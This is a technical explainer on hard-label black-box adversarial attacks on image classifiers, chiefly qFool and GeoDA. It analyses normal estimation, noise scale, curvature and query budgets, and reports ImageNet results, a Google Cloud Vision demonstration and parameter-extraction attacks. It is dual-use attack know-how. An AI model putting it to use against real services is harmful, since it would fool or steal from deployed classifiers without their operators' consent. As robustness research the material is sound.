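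From there, the attacker moves each of the other features in turn until the label changes. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight. The method takes one search per feature, and the number of queries in each search grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. It requires features that vary continuously, as pixel values roughly do. Lowd and Meek proved that, for yes-or-no features, finding even the signs of all the weights is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected.

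A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so the same idea works on one piece at a time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to steal a network's parameters, which requires the normals of many pieces. Starting at a boundary point, the attacker changes the first input by a small amount α, which usually moves the point off the boundary. A binary search then finds the change βᵢ in input i that brings it back. The starting and final points lie on the same plane, so αw₁ + βᵢwᵢ = 0, which gives wᵢ = −αw₁/βᵢ. Repeating the search for every other input gives the whole normal, up to its length and sign.

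Carlini and colleagues applied their attack to a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and about 935,000 parameters, but those experiments relied on access to the network's internals. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) carried out the whole extraction with labels alone, on much smaller trained networks with 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The extracted copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of random inputs.

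For one of the networks with six hidden layers, the attack took about 2^36.6 queries, or 106 billion. Nearly all of them were used to collect 400,000 points where the boundary bends and the two normals that meet at each point. That is about 130,000 queries per normal, including the search for the points. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker can submit any numbers as input and that the network computes with high precision. An online image service may accept only whole-number pixel values, which are too coarse for such small steps.

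For an image with 150,528 values, measuring every coordinate with a 20-query binary search would take about 3 million queries. If the piece of boundary were flat enough, the result would be practically exact, while averaging the same number of noisy labels would leave an error of 16°. But qFool and GeoDA use only thousands of queries. With 20,000, the attacker could measure only 1,000 coordinates. If the normal's length is spread evenly over all the coordinates, those 1,000 give a direction whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.08, compared with 0.28 from averaging. Binary search does worse here because most of its queries refine the value of a single coordinate, which contributes very little to the direction.

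An attacker who only wants to fool a classifier doesn't need an exact copy of its boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's theory to classifiers that divide the input space into two parts, one of them convex. It showed that an attacker can find a nearly optimal evasion without reconstructing the boundary, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

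### The same estimator in one-bit compressed sensing

Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from a small number of measurements. In the one-bit version, each measurement takes the dot product of the unknown signal and a random vector, and keeps only the sign. The attacker faces the same problem, where the signal is the normal w, the random vectors are the ηᵢ, and the labels give the signs.

Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014) analysed the signed average in this setting years before qFool and derived its exact mean squared error in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*. For sign measurements with unit Gaussian vectors, the error is (d − 2/π)/N. Dividing by the squared length of the mean, 2/π, gives almost exactly πd/(2N), the term under the root in the angle formula.

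Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace the estimator to work by David Brillinger in 1982. They explain that it needs a number of samples proportional to d, which matches the information-theoretic limit. An attacker who queries random points and knows nothing else about the normal therefore can't expect a better formula to remove the dependence on the number of pixels.

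The analysis also shows that the average tolerates some wrong labels. If each label is flipped at random with probability p, the mean is multiplied by 1 − 2p but keeps its direction. The attacker then needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries to reach the same angle. Flipping 10 percent of the labels would therefore increase the number of queries by only 56 percent. A binary search is much more fragile, because one wrong label sends it into the wrong half of the interval.

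Another approach is to choose any vector that agrees with every answer. *Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) treats each one-bit measurement as a plane through the space of possible signals, and the answer gives the side on which the true signal lies. Many planes cut the space into small cells, so any vector in the same cell as the true signal is a reasonable estimate. At the budgets of qFool and GeoDA, however, the cells are very large. With 1,000 queries in 150,528 dimensions, the signed average already agrees with all 1,000 labels but is still 86° from the normal.

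Prior knowledge can reduce the number of measurements much further. Plan and colleagues assume the signal lies in a known set and replace the signed average with the nearest point in that set. The number of measurements then depends on the set's effective dimension instead of d. If only s of the d coordinates are nonzero, the number falls from about d to about s·log(2d/s), ignoring constant factors. With s = 1,500 and d = 150,528, that is roughly 8,000.

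### Favouring some directions over others

GeoDA uses prior knowledge to choose the covariance matrix Σ of the noise, so the prior changes the noise before any query instead of correcting the estimate afterwards. Rahmati and colleagues consider two kinds of prior.

One is that useful perturbations tend to vary slowly across the image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. GeoDA can restrict its noise to the m patterns of lowest frequency, s₁, …, s_m, by setting

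Σ = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ.

The noise components then have to cancel in only m dimensions. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for qFool's subspace version, arguing that a limited number of noise vectors covers a small space more evenly than a large one.

The price is that the estimate can never leave the subspace. By Lemma 1, the mean points along Σw, which here is the shadow that the normal casts on the subspace. Rahmati and colleagues mention that a full-rank Σ, meaning one with noise in every direction, is enough to recover w. A low-frequency Σ does not meet this condition. If the shadow has length a, the accuracy on a flat boundary becomes

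cos θ ≈ a/√(1 + πm/(2N)),

which never exceeds a.

Suppose the subspace has one sixteenth of the full space's dimensions (m = 9,408) and the normal's projection onto it has half the normal's length (a = 0.5). With 1,000 queries, using the subspace reduces the search distance from 15.4 to 7.9 times the minimum. With 20,000, the reduction is only from 3.6 to 2.6. With a million, the subspace makes the result worse, because the distance cannot fall below 2 times the minimum, while sampling noise from the full space brings it down to 1.1. When queries are few, the subspace helps whenever a is larger than √(m/d), here 0.25, which is the value a random subspace of the same size would give.

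Restricting the noise to the subspace also works better than drawing it from the full space and projecting the estimate onto the subspace afterwards. In this example, projecting after 1,000 full-space queries would bring no gain, because the part of the noise outside the subspace would still influence the labels. If the attacker discards that part, its influence on the labels is random error.

The other prior is a direction borrowed from another model. Adversarial perturbations often work on several networks, so an attacker with full access to one network can compute a normal there, g, and favour it in attacking the other:

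Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ.

The mean then points along βw + (1 − β)(g·w)g. With β = 1, the noise is equally strong in all directions. With β = 0, every noise vector lies on the line through g, so the attacker learns from the labels only which direction along that line leads to the adversarial side. Intermediate values favor g but still search other directions. Using g can save many queries. If g·w = 0.3, following g alone reaches a flat boundary at 3.3 times the minimal distance, which is slightly better than the result of 20,000 queries with uniform noise. Rahmati and colleagues suggest that the attacker can also use the estimate from an earlier iteration as g.

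They tested the borrowed direction by running DeepFool on a ResNet-34 and attacking a ResNet-50, and reported a significant improvement. This is a favourable case because the two networks belong to the same family. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* warns that attacks guided by another model lose much of their efficiency when the architectures differ, for instance between a convolutional network and a transformer. Its own attack instead uses the source image's frequency statistics to choose a starting direction without any queries.

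Rahmati and colleagues report that noise drawn from the low-frequency subspace gives L2 perturbations about 27 percent smaller than full-space noise. In their main ImageNet test, this advantage shrank as the query budget grew. The subspace reduced the median L2 norm from 11.76 to 8.16 (31 percent) at 1,000 queries, from 3.35 to 2.51 (25 percent) at 5,000, and from 1.06 to 1.01 (5 percent) at 20,000. This pattern is expected if the subspace contains only part of the normal vector. The L-infinity advantage was still large at 20,000 queries, where the subspace reduced the median norm from 0.009 to 0.003.

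## How large the sampling noise should be

The boundary point that the binary search finds lies slightly to one side of the boundary, so the sampling noise must be large enough to reach the other side. The boundary also curves, so the noise must be small enough for the flat approximation to hold over the region it covers. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and a noise vector has length about σ√d.

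Rahmati and colleagues show both limits in a small test. They took one random boundary point, queried the classifier 1,000 times with noise added to that point, and plotted the share of correct labels for values of σ from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. When σ was too small, no query returned the correct label, because their binary search keeps the adversarial end of its final interval. When σ was too large, no query did either, because the noise had changed the images too much. They choose σ so that correct and wrong labels are about equally common.

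Simple calculations show why an even split is a sensible target and how far σ can be from the value that produces it, but one boundary point cannot show how much the usable range varies.

### The error left by the binary search

Suppose x_B lies a distance Δ inside the adversarial side of a flat boundary. A noisy copy gets the correct label only if the noise moves it back by more than Δ along the normal. The noise in that direction has standard deviation σ, so the outcome depends only on the ratio s = Δ/σ. The share of wrong labels is Φ(s), the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. The mean of the signed noise vectors still points along w, but its length falls to

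√(2/π) · σ · e^(−s²/2).

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) obtain this factor for PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that tolerates random labels. (Their printed exponent multiplies Δ by the noise scale, but their definition requires dividing by it.) The random residue along the boundary does not shrink when the signal does, so the attacker needs e^(s²) times as many queries to reach the same angle.

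| s | Wrong labels | Queries needed, relative to s = 0 | The same, after subtracting the average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 55 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 8,100 | 44 |

The last column uses a correction from Chen and colleagues, who subtract the average label from every label before summing. When nearly all labels are +1, the signed sum is close to a plain sum of random vectors, which contains almost no information about the boundary. The subtraction removes most of that random part and leaves the expected direction unchanged. qFool and GeoDA use the signed sum without this correction.

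Chen and colleagues also match the noise to the precision of the search. Their noise vectors have a length of 1/d times the distance to the source image, so σ is d^(−3/2) times that distance. Their binary search stops when the gap shrinks to σ. The offset Δ can't exceed the gap, so s is at most 1 and the number of queries is at most 2.7 times the minimum.

Reducing the offset takes few queries, because each further query in the binary search halves it. Going from s = 2 to s = 1 takes one query and reduces the number of queries the plain estimate needs from 55 times the minimum to 2.7 times. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore end the search when one more query there would save less than one query in estimating the normal.

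### What curvature does to the labels

Neither the qFool paper nor the GeoDA paper works out how curvature affects the labels. The derivation below is original. It treats the boundary as a quadratic surface and initially assumes that x_B lies exactly on it.

Write each noise vector as σg along the normal plus σz along the tangent plane, where g is a standard normal number and z is a vector of d − 1 such numbers. Let K be the curvature matrix, whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, with a positive sign where the boundary bends towards the source image. After a sideways move of σz, the boundary lies ½σ²·zᵀKz below the tangent plane, on the source image's side. The label is therefore wrong when

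g + ½σ·zᵀKz > 0.

The average of zᵀKz is tr K, the sum of all the principal curvatures. If many directions contribute, zᵀKz stays close to this average, so the curvature has almost the same effect on every noise vector. It acts like an offset with

s = σ·tr(K)/2.

The share of wrong labels is then Φ(σ·tr(K)/2), and the signal shrinks by a factor of exp(−(σ·tr(K))²/8). Since tr(K) is the mean curvature times d − 1, the mean curvature determines how much the signal shrinks.

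For example, suppose the boundary of an ImageNet classifier bends towards the source image with a radius of 100 in every direction. With σ = 0.0002, a noise vector moves about 0.078 sideways, and over that distance the boundary drops by 0.00003. The typical movement along the normal is 0.0002, so s = 0.00003/0.0002 = 0.15. About 56 percent of the labels are wrong, and the attacker needs only 2 percent more queries than the minimum. With σ = 0.002, s is 1.5, 93 percent of the labels are wrong, and the attacker needs almost ten times the minimum number of queries. With σ = 0.02, s is 15 and the labels contain practically no information.

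Sharp curvature in a few directions does much less harm. If the boundary has a radius of curvature of only 1 in 200 directions and is flat in all the others, tr K is 200 instead of 1,505, and s is 0.02 at σ = 0.0002.

Real ImageNet boundaries may be flatter than the one in the first example. The random-subspace experiment of 2016 suggested a typical radius of about 1,300 times the minimal distance. *CGBA* reached a median perturbation of 0.59 on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries. If the minimal distance is about 0.6, the radius is about 780, and s reaches 1 in size only when σ is about 0.01. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different networks.

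Curvature of this kind increases the number of queries needed but doesn't bias the estimated direction. Replacing z with −z leaves zᵀKz unchanged, so the two noise vectors get the same label while their sideways parts are opposite. Those parts cancel on average for any K, so the expected direction is still w.

### Combining the two limits

If x_B is also off the boundary by Δ, the two effects add:

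s = Δ/σ + σ·tr(K)/2.

With a radius of 100 and an offset of 0.00001, s reaches its minimum of 0.17 at σ = 0.00012. It stays below 1 for σ between about 0.00001 and 0.0013, which differ by a factor of more than 100, so the attacker does not have to choose σ precisely.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similarly wide range of workable noise sizes on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They varied the length of HopSkipJumpAttack's noise vectors from 1/d of the distance to the source image to the full distance, and adjusted the tolerance of the binary search in proportion. The results hardly changed over several orders of magnitude. For their own attack they chose a length of √d/100 times the distance, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.55 times the distance and 1,700 times the original setting. They wanted large noise because a classifier with random outputs gives its least reliable labels near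 the boundary, but they name curvature as one limit on how large the noise can be. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same mean curvature gives a tr K 49 times as large, and the workable range could be narrower for larger images.

A curved boundary can also split the labels evenly. On a saddle-shaped boundary with tr K = 0, the split is even at every σ, but the signal still weakens once the noise is large enough for zᵀKz to vary much. If the boundary bends away from the source image, tr K is negative, and at one value of σ the curvature exactly offsets the error of the binary search. The labels split evenly at that σ, and the signal is close to full strength.

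The quadratic model does not fully explain GeoDA's test results at the largest values of σ. Fawzi and colleagues found mostly negative curvature near natural images, which should make most labels correct as σ grows, but Rahmati and colleagues saw only wrong ones. When σ is close to 1, a noise vector is longer than the image, so the shape of the boundary near x_B no longer determines the label.

### What would bias the direction

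The cancellation fails if the boundary has a different shape on opposite sides of x_B. This happens near a junction, where a third class appears on one side only, and wherever the curvature changes along the surface. A small third-order term in the boundary's shape tilts the expected direction by an amount proportional to σ², so using less noise reduces the tilt but making more queries does not.

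Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers such cases. If the gradient of the score difference S changes by at most L per unit of distance, the cosine between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where δ is the length of the noise vectors. The ratio L/‖∇S‖ limits how sharply the boundary can bend. If it is 0.01, which allows a radius of 100, the bound is positive only for δ below 0.0006, or σ below 0.0000016. It therefore guarantees nothing at σ = 0.0002, where a quadratic boundary of that radius would cause no bias and almost no loss. The theorem has to allow for the worst arrangement of bends, while the quadratic model assumes a symmetric one.

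The noise can also be asymmetric. GeoDA's low-frequency noise shifts the expected direction from w to Σw even on a flat boundary. The limited range of pixel values also causes asymmetry. Chen and colleagues clip altered images to between 0 and 1 by default. If a pixel is already at 1, clipping removes any noise that would brighten it, so only about half of the noise vectors change that pixel. An attacker who sums the noise as originally drawn will give the pixel roughly half its proper weight.

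### qFool's rule for adjusting the noise

Liu and colleagues adjust the noise during the attack. They give all noise vectors in a round the same length ω, which corresponds to σ√d, and update it by

ω_(k+1) = ω_k · (1 + φ_k·e_k), with φ_k = −sign(e_k) · φ_(k−1) and φ₀ = −1.

Here e_k is one half minus the share of wrong labels in round k, and φ_k determines whether the noise grows or shrinks. The order of subtraction is an assumption, because the description doesn't specify it.

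Suppose 84 percent of the labels are wrong in round 0. Then e₀ = −0.34, and the length becomes ω₀ × (1 + 0.34) = 1.34ω₀. If an offset equal to σ caused the errors, the longer noise reduces s from 1 to 0.75, and the share of wrong labels falls to 77 percent. In round 1, e₁ = −0.27 and φ₁ = −(−1) × (−1) = −1, so the rule increases the length by another 27 percent and the share of wrong labels keeps falling, though slowly.

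The same 84 percent could also come from noise that is too large for a boundary bending towards the source image. The rule applies the same correction, which now makes the split worse. The table follows both cases, keeping the offset or the curvature the same throughout:

| Round | Length ÷ ω₀ (offset) | Wrong labels (offset) | Length ÷ ω₀ (curvature) | Wrong labels (curvature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
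| 0 | 1 | 84% | 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 1.34 | 77% | 1.34 | 91% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 72% | 1.89 | 97% |
| 3 | 2.08 | 68% | 2.78 | 99.7% |

With the opposite sign for e_k, a persistent majority of wrong labels would make the noise shrink and grow in alternate rounds. With either sign, the rule cannot distinguish the two causes, because it uses only the size and sign of the imbalance and the previous φ. An attacker could distinguish them by trying two noise lengths and comparing the label splits.

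Liu and colleagues overstate the rule's effect when they write that it always ensures an even distribution of noise vectors on both sides of the boundary. Their attack used at most four iterations per image, allowing only three adjustments. Each adjustment multiplies the length by between 0.5 and 1.5, so three can multiply it by at most about 3.4 in total. The starting length ω₀ therefore has to be reasonable already, which is easier because a wide range of lengths works.

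### Values in practice

*CGBA* uses σ = 0.0002 for images scaled between 0 and 1. The version of GeoDA in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, is based on the original code and has the same default. For an image 10 units from its source, 0.0002 is over 1,000 times the noise that Chen and colleagues' formula gives.

The library's documentation calls σ a variance, and Rahmati and colleagues also write the covariance matrix as σ times the identity. If 0.0002 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.014, which is 71 times larger. On a boundary with a radius of 100, s would then be about 11 and the labels would be useless. *CGBA*, which shares two authors with GeoDA, calls 0.0002 a standard deviation, so that is probably the intended meaning.

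The library's binary search stops by default at an L2 gap of 0.1, which is large compared with this noise. The resulting offset from the boundary is at most the gap times the cosine of the angle between the search line and the normal. When the boundary point is at twice the minimal distance, that cosine is 0.5 on a flat boundary, so the offset can reach 0.05, or 250σ. Nearly every label would then be wrong unless the search ended much closer to the boundary. Eight more binary search queries would bring the offset below σ.

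Noise with σ = 0.0002 is also only about one twentieth of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale, so rounding removes practically all of it if a service accepts only whole levels. With σ = 0.002, about a third of the pixel values would change by a level. On a boundary that bends towards the source image, this larger noise would still cause little loss of signal at a radius of 780 (s = 0.19), but at a radius of 100 the attacker would need almost ten times as many queries.

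## How qFool works and what it achieved

qFool runs in a loop. Each iteration starts at a boundary point, estimates the normal there from noisy copies, and uses the estimate to look for a boundary point closer to the source image. The non-targeted and targeted versions share the estimator but make different moves once they have the normal.

### The non-targeted attack

Liu and colleagues use these steps when any wrong label will do:

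1. Add Gaussian noise to the source image until the label changes, then find a boundary point x_B by binary search along the line between the two images.
2. Query many noisy copies of x_B and add up the signed noise vectors to get ŵ.
3. Return to the source image x and search along ŵ for the distance β at which the label changes. The new boundary point is x + βŵ.
4. Use this point as the next x_B and go back to step 2, until the query budget runs out.

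The two-dimensional example from earlier sections shows one iteration. The source image is at (0, 0), the boundary point is at (5, 0), and the minimal distance from the source to the boundary is 3. Four noisy queries gave a signed sum of (0.5, 2.7), which is ŵ = (0.18, 0.98) when scaled to unit length. A search from the source along this direction meets the boundary at (0.61, 3.29), so the perturbation shrinks from 5 to 3.35.

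The old boundary point affects the new one only through the normal estimated there. On a perfectly flat boundary the normal is the same everywhere, so moving to a better point would not help. It would make the result worse, because qFool estimates the normal from scratch in each iteration and so has to split its queries between estimates. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the angle formula gives a perturbation of 5.0 times the minimal distance after 10,000 queries at a single point, and 6.9 times after two iterations of 5,000 queries each.

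Repeating the loop makes sense only because real boundaries curve. If the radius of curvature is 100, moving 40 along the boundary turns the normal by about 23 degrees, while moving 5 turns it by only 3 degrees. The normal is therefore more useful at a point close to the boundary point nearest the original image. Liu and colleagues give essentially this reason for improving the starting point before using most of the queries.

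qFool's pseudocode returns the result of the last iteration without checking that it improves on the one before. Suppose the first iteration uses 9,500 queries and the second uses the remaining 500. On a flat boundary, the first would reach 5.1 times the minimal distance and the second 21.8 times, and qFool would return the second. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the closest adversarial image found so far.

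### How many queries each iteration gets

qFool decides during the attack how many queries to spend at each boundary point. It makes a small batch of queries, estimates the normal, and searches along it. Then it adds another batch at the same point, re-estimates the normal from all the queries made there, and searches again. The iteration ends when an extra batch no longer shrinks the perturbation fast enough. Liu and colleagues call the method heuristic and greedy, since it looks only at the latest gain and does not plan ahead.

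The paper gives no values for the batch size or the threshold. With batches of 500, the flat-boundary formula predicts these gains:

| Queries at this point | Perturbation ÷ minimal distance | Reduction from the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.8 | |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 29% |
| 1,500 | 12.6 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 10.9 | 13% |
| 2,500 | 9.8 | 10% |

If the threshold were 15 percent per batch, this iteration and the next would each end after 2,000 queries, because on a flat boundary the gain from another batch depends only on how many queries the estimate already includes.

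When Liu and colleagues gave qFool 10,000 queries for each of 250 images, it divided them very unevenly among its iterations. No image needed more than four iterations. More than 30 percent needed only two, with most of the queries used in the second, and for the others the last iteration also used the most. The flat approximation cannot explain this. Curvature may limit what extra queries can achieve at a poor starting point, and the noise length, which qFool adjusts as it goes, may still be unsuitable in the early iterations.

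They take the pattern as a sign that the algorithm's logic is reasonable and effective. But they did not test other splits of the same budget, so the experiment shows how the rule divides the queries but not whether that division is good. GeoDA later replaced the rule with an allocation calculated in advance.

The pseudocode also doesn't match the description of the rule. It divides the distance between the new boundary point and the iteration's starting point by the number of queries, and continues while this ratio is at most ε times its previous value. The inequality is probably reversed, since the attack should continue when the gain is large. As printed, the first comparison involves zero divided by zero, and the next one ends every iteration after a single batch, which contradicts the reported split.

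Distance from the starting point is a questionable measure of progress. In the two-dimensional example, moving from (5, 0) to the nearest boundary point at (1.8, 2.4) covers a distance of 4 but shortens the perturbation by only 2. Anyone reimplementing qFool would do better to follow the prose and compare perturbation lengths.

In qFool, the attacker can send all the queries in a batch in parallel, because each noisy copy depends only on x_B and its own noise vector. The Boundary Attack has to wait more often, because each move starts where the previous one ended. At 10,000 queries, Liu and colleagues count about 3 iterations for qFool and about 500 for the Boundary Attack.

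Those counts overstate the difference in waiting time, because the greedy rule requires a binary search after every batch, and each query in a binary search depends on the previous answer. With batches of 500 and ten queries per search, an attack with 10,000 noisy queries would have 20 batches and 200 search queries, so the attacker would wait for answers about 220 times rather than three.

### Results of the non-targeted attack

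Liu and colleagues tested qFool on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, using 250 randomly chosen images from the ImageNet validation set. The design and the measure closely follow those of Brendel and colleagues, who had used the same three architectures and the same number of images. The measure is the median, over the images, of the squared L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the number of pixel values.

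For the same perturbation size, qFool needed fewer queries than the Boundary Attack on all three networks. The exact figures come from a smaller comparison on 50 images, with about 10,000 queries for each hard-label attack:

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.15 × 10⁻³ | 1.79 × 10⁻³ |
| qFool, full space | 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
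| qFool, subspace | 6.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepFool (white-box) | 2.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

These errors are squared, so they overstate the differences in perturbation length. On ResNet-50 they correspond to L2 norms of about 13.2 for the Boundary Attack, 3.9 for qFool in full space and 2.5 for qFool in the subspace. A typical pixel value changes by 8.6, 2.6 and 1.6 brightness levels out of 255, respectively. qFool's full-space perturbation is about 3.3 times shorter than the Boundary Attack's on ResNet-50, 6.3 times shorter on VGG-19 and 2.7 times shorter on Inception-v3.

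This comparison is about speed. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used over 100 times as many queries as qFool did here and reached a far smaller error. The absolute figures in the two papers are not strictly comparable, however. For example, DeepFool's score on Inception-v3 is about 12 times higher in Liu and colleagues' table than in Brendel and colleagues'.

DeepFool's perturbations also allow a rough test of the flat-boundary formula. DeepFool's score on ResNet-50 corresponds to an L2 norm of 0.16. (Rahmati and colleagues later list it as 0.026, which is the square of 0.16, so they probably forgot to take the root.) If DeepFool's perturbation is close to minimal, full-space qFool could reduce its own perturbation to 5 to 7 times that length on a flat boundary, depending on whether the last iteration gets all 10,000 queries or half of them.

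On VGG-19, qFool's perturbation was 6.5 times as long as DeepFool's, as the formula predicts. On ResNet-50 it was 25 times as long. On Inception-v3, which takes larger images, it was 20 times as long, while the formula predicts 7 to 9 times. The flat approximation therefore predicts the perturbation length well for VGG-19 but underestimates it for the other two networks. Boundaries that bend away from the source image would have this effect, but badly chosen noise could too.

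The subspace version draws its noise only from the 75 by 75 lowest-frequency patterns of the discrete cosine transform, about one ninth of the dimensions of a 224 by 224 image. Liu and colleagues chose this size by attacking the three networks with 250 images from the training set. The best sizes ranged from 70 by 70 to 90 by 90. A real attacker could not tune the size on the target so easily, but the similar values for three different architectures suggest that a size tuned on another network would work.

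Using the subspace shortened the perturbation by 37 percent on ResNet-50. If all 10,000 queries had gone into one estimate on a flat boundary, that gain would mean the normal's projection onto the subspace is about 0.6 times as long as the normal. With a random subspace of the same size, the projection would be only a third as long as the normal. The gain on Inception-v3 was 15 percent, perhaps because 75 by 75 patterns cover a smaller share of its 299 by 299 images.

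In a small 2019 demonstration, Liu and colleagues also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, using only its top tag. The tag for one picture changed from "dog like mammal" to "hair" after 1,500 queries, and the tag for a picture of a flag changed to "sky" after 500.

### The targeted attack

A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class, which may be very far from the source image. Liu and colleagues state that the boundary between the original and target regions therefore cannot be treated as flat, and that a normal estimated at the first boundary point would not give a good direction for moving from the source image.

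They replace the search along the normal with a short step off the boundary. From x_B, the attack moves a small distance δ in the estimated normal direction to a point

Q = x_B + δŵ,

which should lie inside the target region. It then searches along the line from the source image through Q, and the boundary point it finds there becomes the next x_B. The greedy query rule is the same as before.

With the exact normal and δ = 1, the attack in the two-dimensional example moves from (5, 0) to Q = (5.6, 0.8). The line from the source to Q crosses the boundary at (4.2, 0.6), which shortens the perturbation from 5 to 4.24. The next two rounds shorten it to 3.75 and then 3.44. Each round removes a quarter of the perturbation's component along the boundary. The search along the normal would have reached the minimum of 3 in one step.

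A short step works better when the estimate of the normal is poor. If the distances are the same but the image has 150,528 values and the attacker uses 1,000 queries to estimate the normal, the cosine between ŵ and w is about 0.065. On a flat boundary, the search along ŵ would end at a distance of 46, about nine times as far from the image as the point where the attacker estimated the normal. A short step keeps most of the attack's earlier progress. The best δ here is about 0.35, which shortens the perturbation from 5 to 4.99, while any δ above 0.7 lengthens it.

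This arithmetic also shows why targeted attacks take so many queries. The paper does not give the size of δ or a method for adjusting it. If Q falls outside the target region, the binary search has no adversarial endpoint to start from.

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, uses almost the same move. It sets the step length during the attack, starting with a long step and halving it until the new point is on the adversarial side. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of attacks that do not need access to the model's parameters, date the first public version of qFool to 26 March 2019 and that of HopSkipJumpAttack to 3 April.

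Liu and colleagues tested the targeted version on another set of 250 ImageNet pairs, each with a random target label and a random image of that class. During the first several thousand queries, qFool found much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack. The two attacks' perturbations were the same size at about 100,000 queries, so qFool is better only when fewer queries are allowed.

The perturbations were still fairly large at that point. In nine attacks on a picture of a school bus, the targets were "French loaf", "golden retriever" and "sunflower", with three starting images for each. After about 100,000 queries, the mean squared error ranged from 3.08 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.91 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to typical changes of 4.5 to 7.6 brightness levels. The non-targeted attack had produced smaller perturbations on every network with a tenth of the queries.

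A starting image closer to the source did not reliably give a better result. Of the nine attacks, the one that started from a picture of a golden retriever had the largest initial error, 0.211, and the smallest final error. One that started from a sunflower picture had an initial error of 0.126 but ended with more than twice the retriever's final error. Liu and colleagues suggest that images with similar pixels may still differ in the features the network uses. The correlation between initial and final error across the nine attacks is about −0.2, too weak to mean much in so small a sample.

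The subspace helped here too. In one example, the attack used 50,000 queries to make VGG-19 classify a cardoon (a thistle-like plant) as a "vase", and the subspace reduced the error from 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.12 × 10⁻⁴.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that boundary geometry usually becomes useful only when the adversarial image lies in a narrow region where moves towards the source image are likely to change the label. Its attack therefore starts by using edges in the images to bring the target image closer to the source, without estimating a normal to the boundary. A geometric attack can then continue from there.

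### What the paper leaves out

The qFool paper does not report an overall success rate, as Mahmood and Rathbun point out. The non-targeted attack almost always ends with a wrong label, because its final search stops at a point where the label changes. A useful success rate would therefore count the images whose perturbation stays below some size limit. Liu and colleagues define such a limit when they state the problem, and they write that the subspace version maintains "a high fooling rate", but they give no figure. Their medians do not show how badly the attack does on the harder half of the images.

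The qFool paper also does not prove that the attack converges. The targeted version stops when the perturbation is parallel to the boundary's normal. This condition holds at the nearest boundary point, but on a curved boundary it can also hold at points farther away, so meeting it does not guarantee a minimal perturbation. Rahmati and colleagues call qFool heuristic for such reasons, and prove that GeoDA converges under a limit on the boundary's curvature.

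qFool minimizes only the L2 norm. In the flat approximation, the estimated normal is the best search direction for that norm, but generally not for the L1 or L-infinity norm. Rahmati and colleagues treat qFool as a special case of their framework, in which the same estimated normal leads to a different perturbation for each norm.

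## GeoDA's perturbations for the L2, L-infinity and L1 norms

To limit the largest change to any pixel value, or to change as few values as possible, an attacker has to move the image in a direction other than the estimated normal.

### The shortest way to a plane

The linearized problem is to minimize the size of v subject to w·v = c, where c = w·(x_B − x). The general p-norm is ‖v‖_p = (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p), which gives the L1 norm for p = 1, the L2 norm for p = 2, and the L-infinity norm as p goes to infinity. Hölder's inequality states that

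w·v ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖v‖_p, with q = p/(p − 1).

Every v that reaches the plane has w·v = c, so its size is at least c/‖w‖_q.

To reach this minimum, the two sides of the inequality must be equal. This requires every v_i to have the same sign as w_i, and |v_i|^p to be proportional to |w_i|^q. Taking the p-th root makes |v_i| proportional to |w_i|^(q/p), and q/p equals q − 1. The condition w·v = c then fixes the scale:

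v_i = c · sign(w_i)|w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

As an example, let w = (3, 2, 1) and c = 6. Here w doesn't need to have length 1, because multiplying w and c by the same factor leaves v unchanged. For the L2 norm, q is 2 and v is 6w/14. For the L-infinity norm, q is 1, so the exponent is zero and every coordinate changes by 6/6 = 1. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates in the coordinate where w is largest. The solution is (1.98, 0.03, 0.00) at p = 1.1 and (2, 0, 0) at p = 1.

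| Norm minimized | Perturbation | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1.29, 0.86, 0.43) | 1.60 | 1.29 | 2.57 |
| L-infinity | (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

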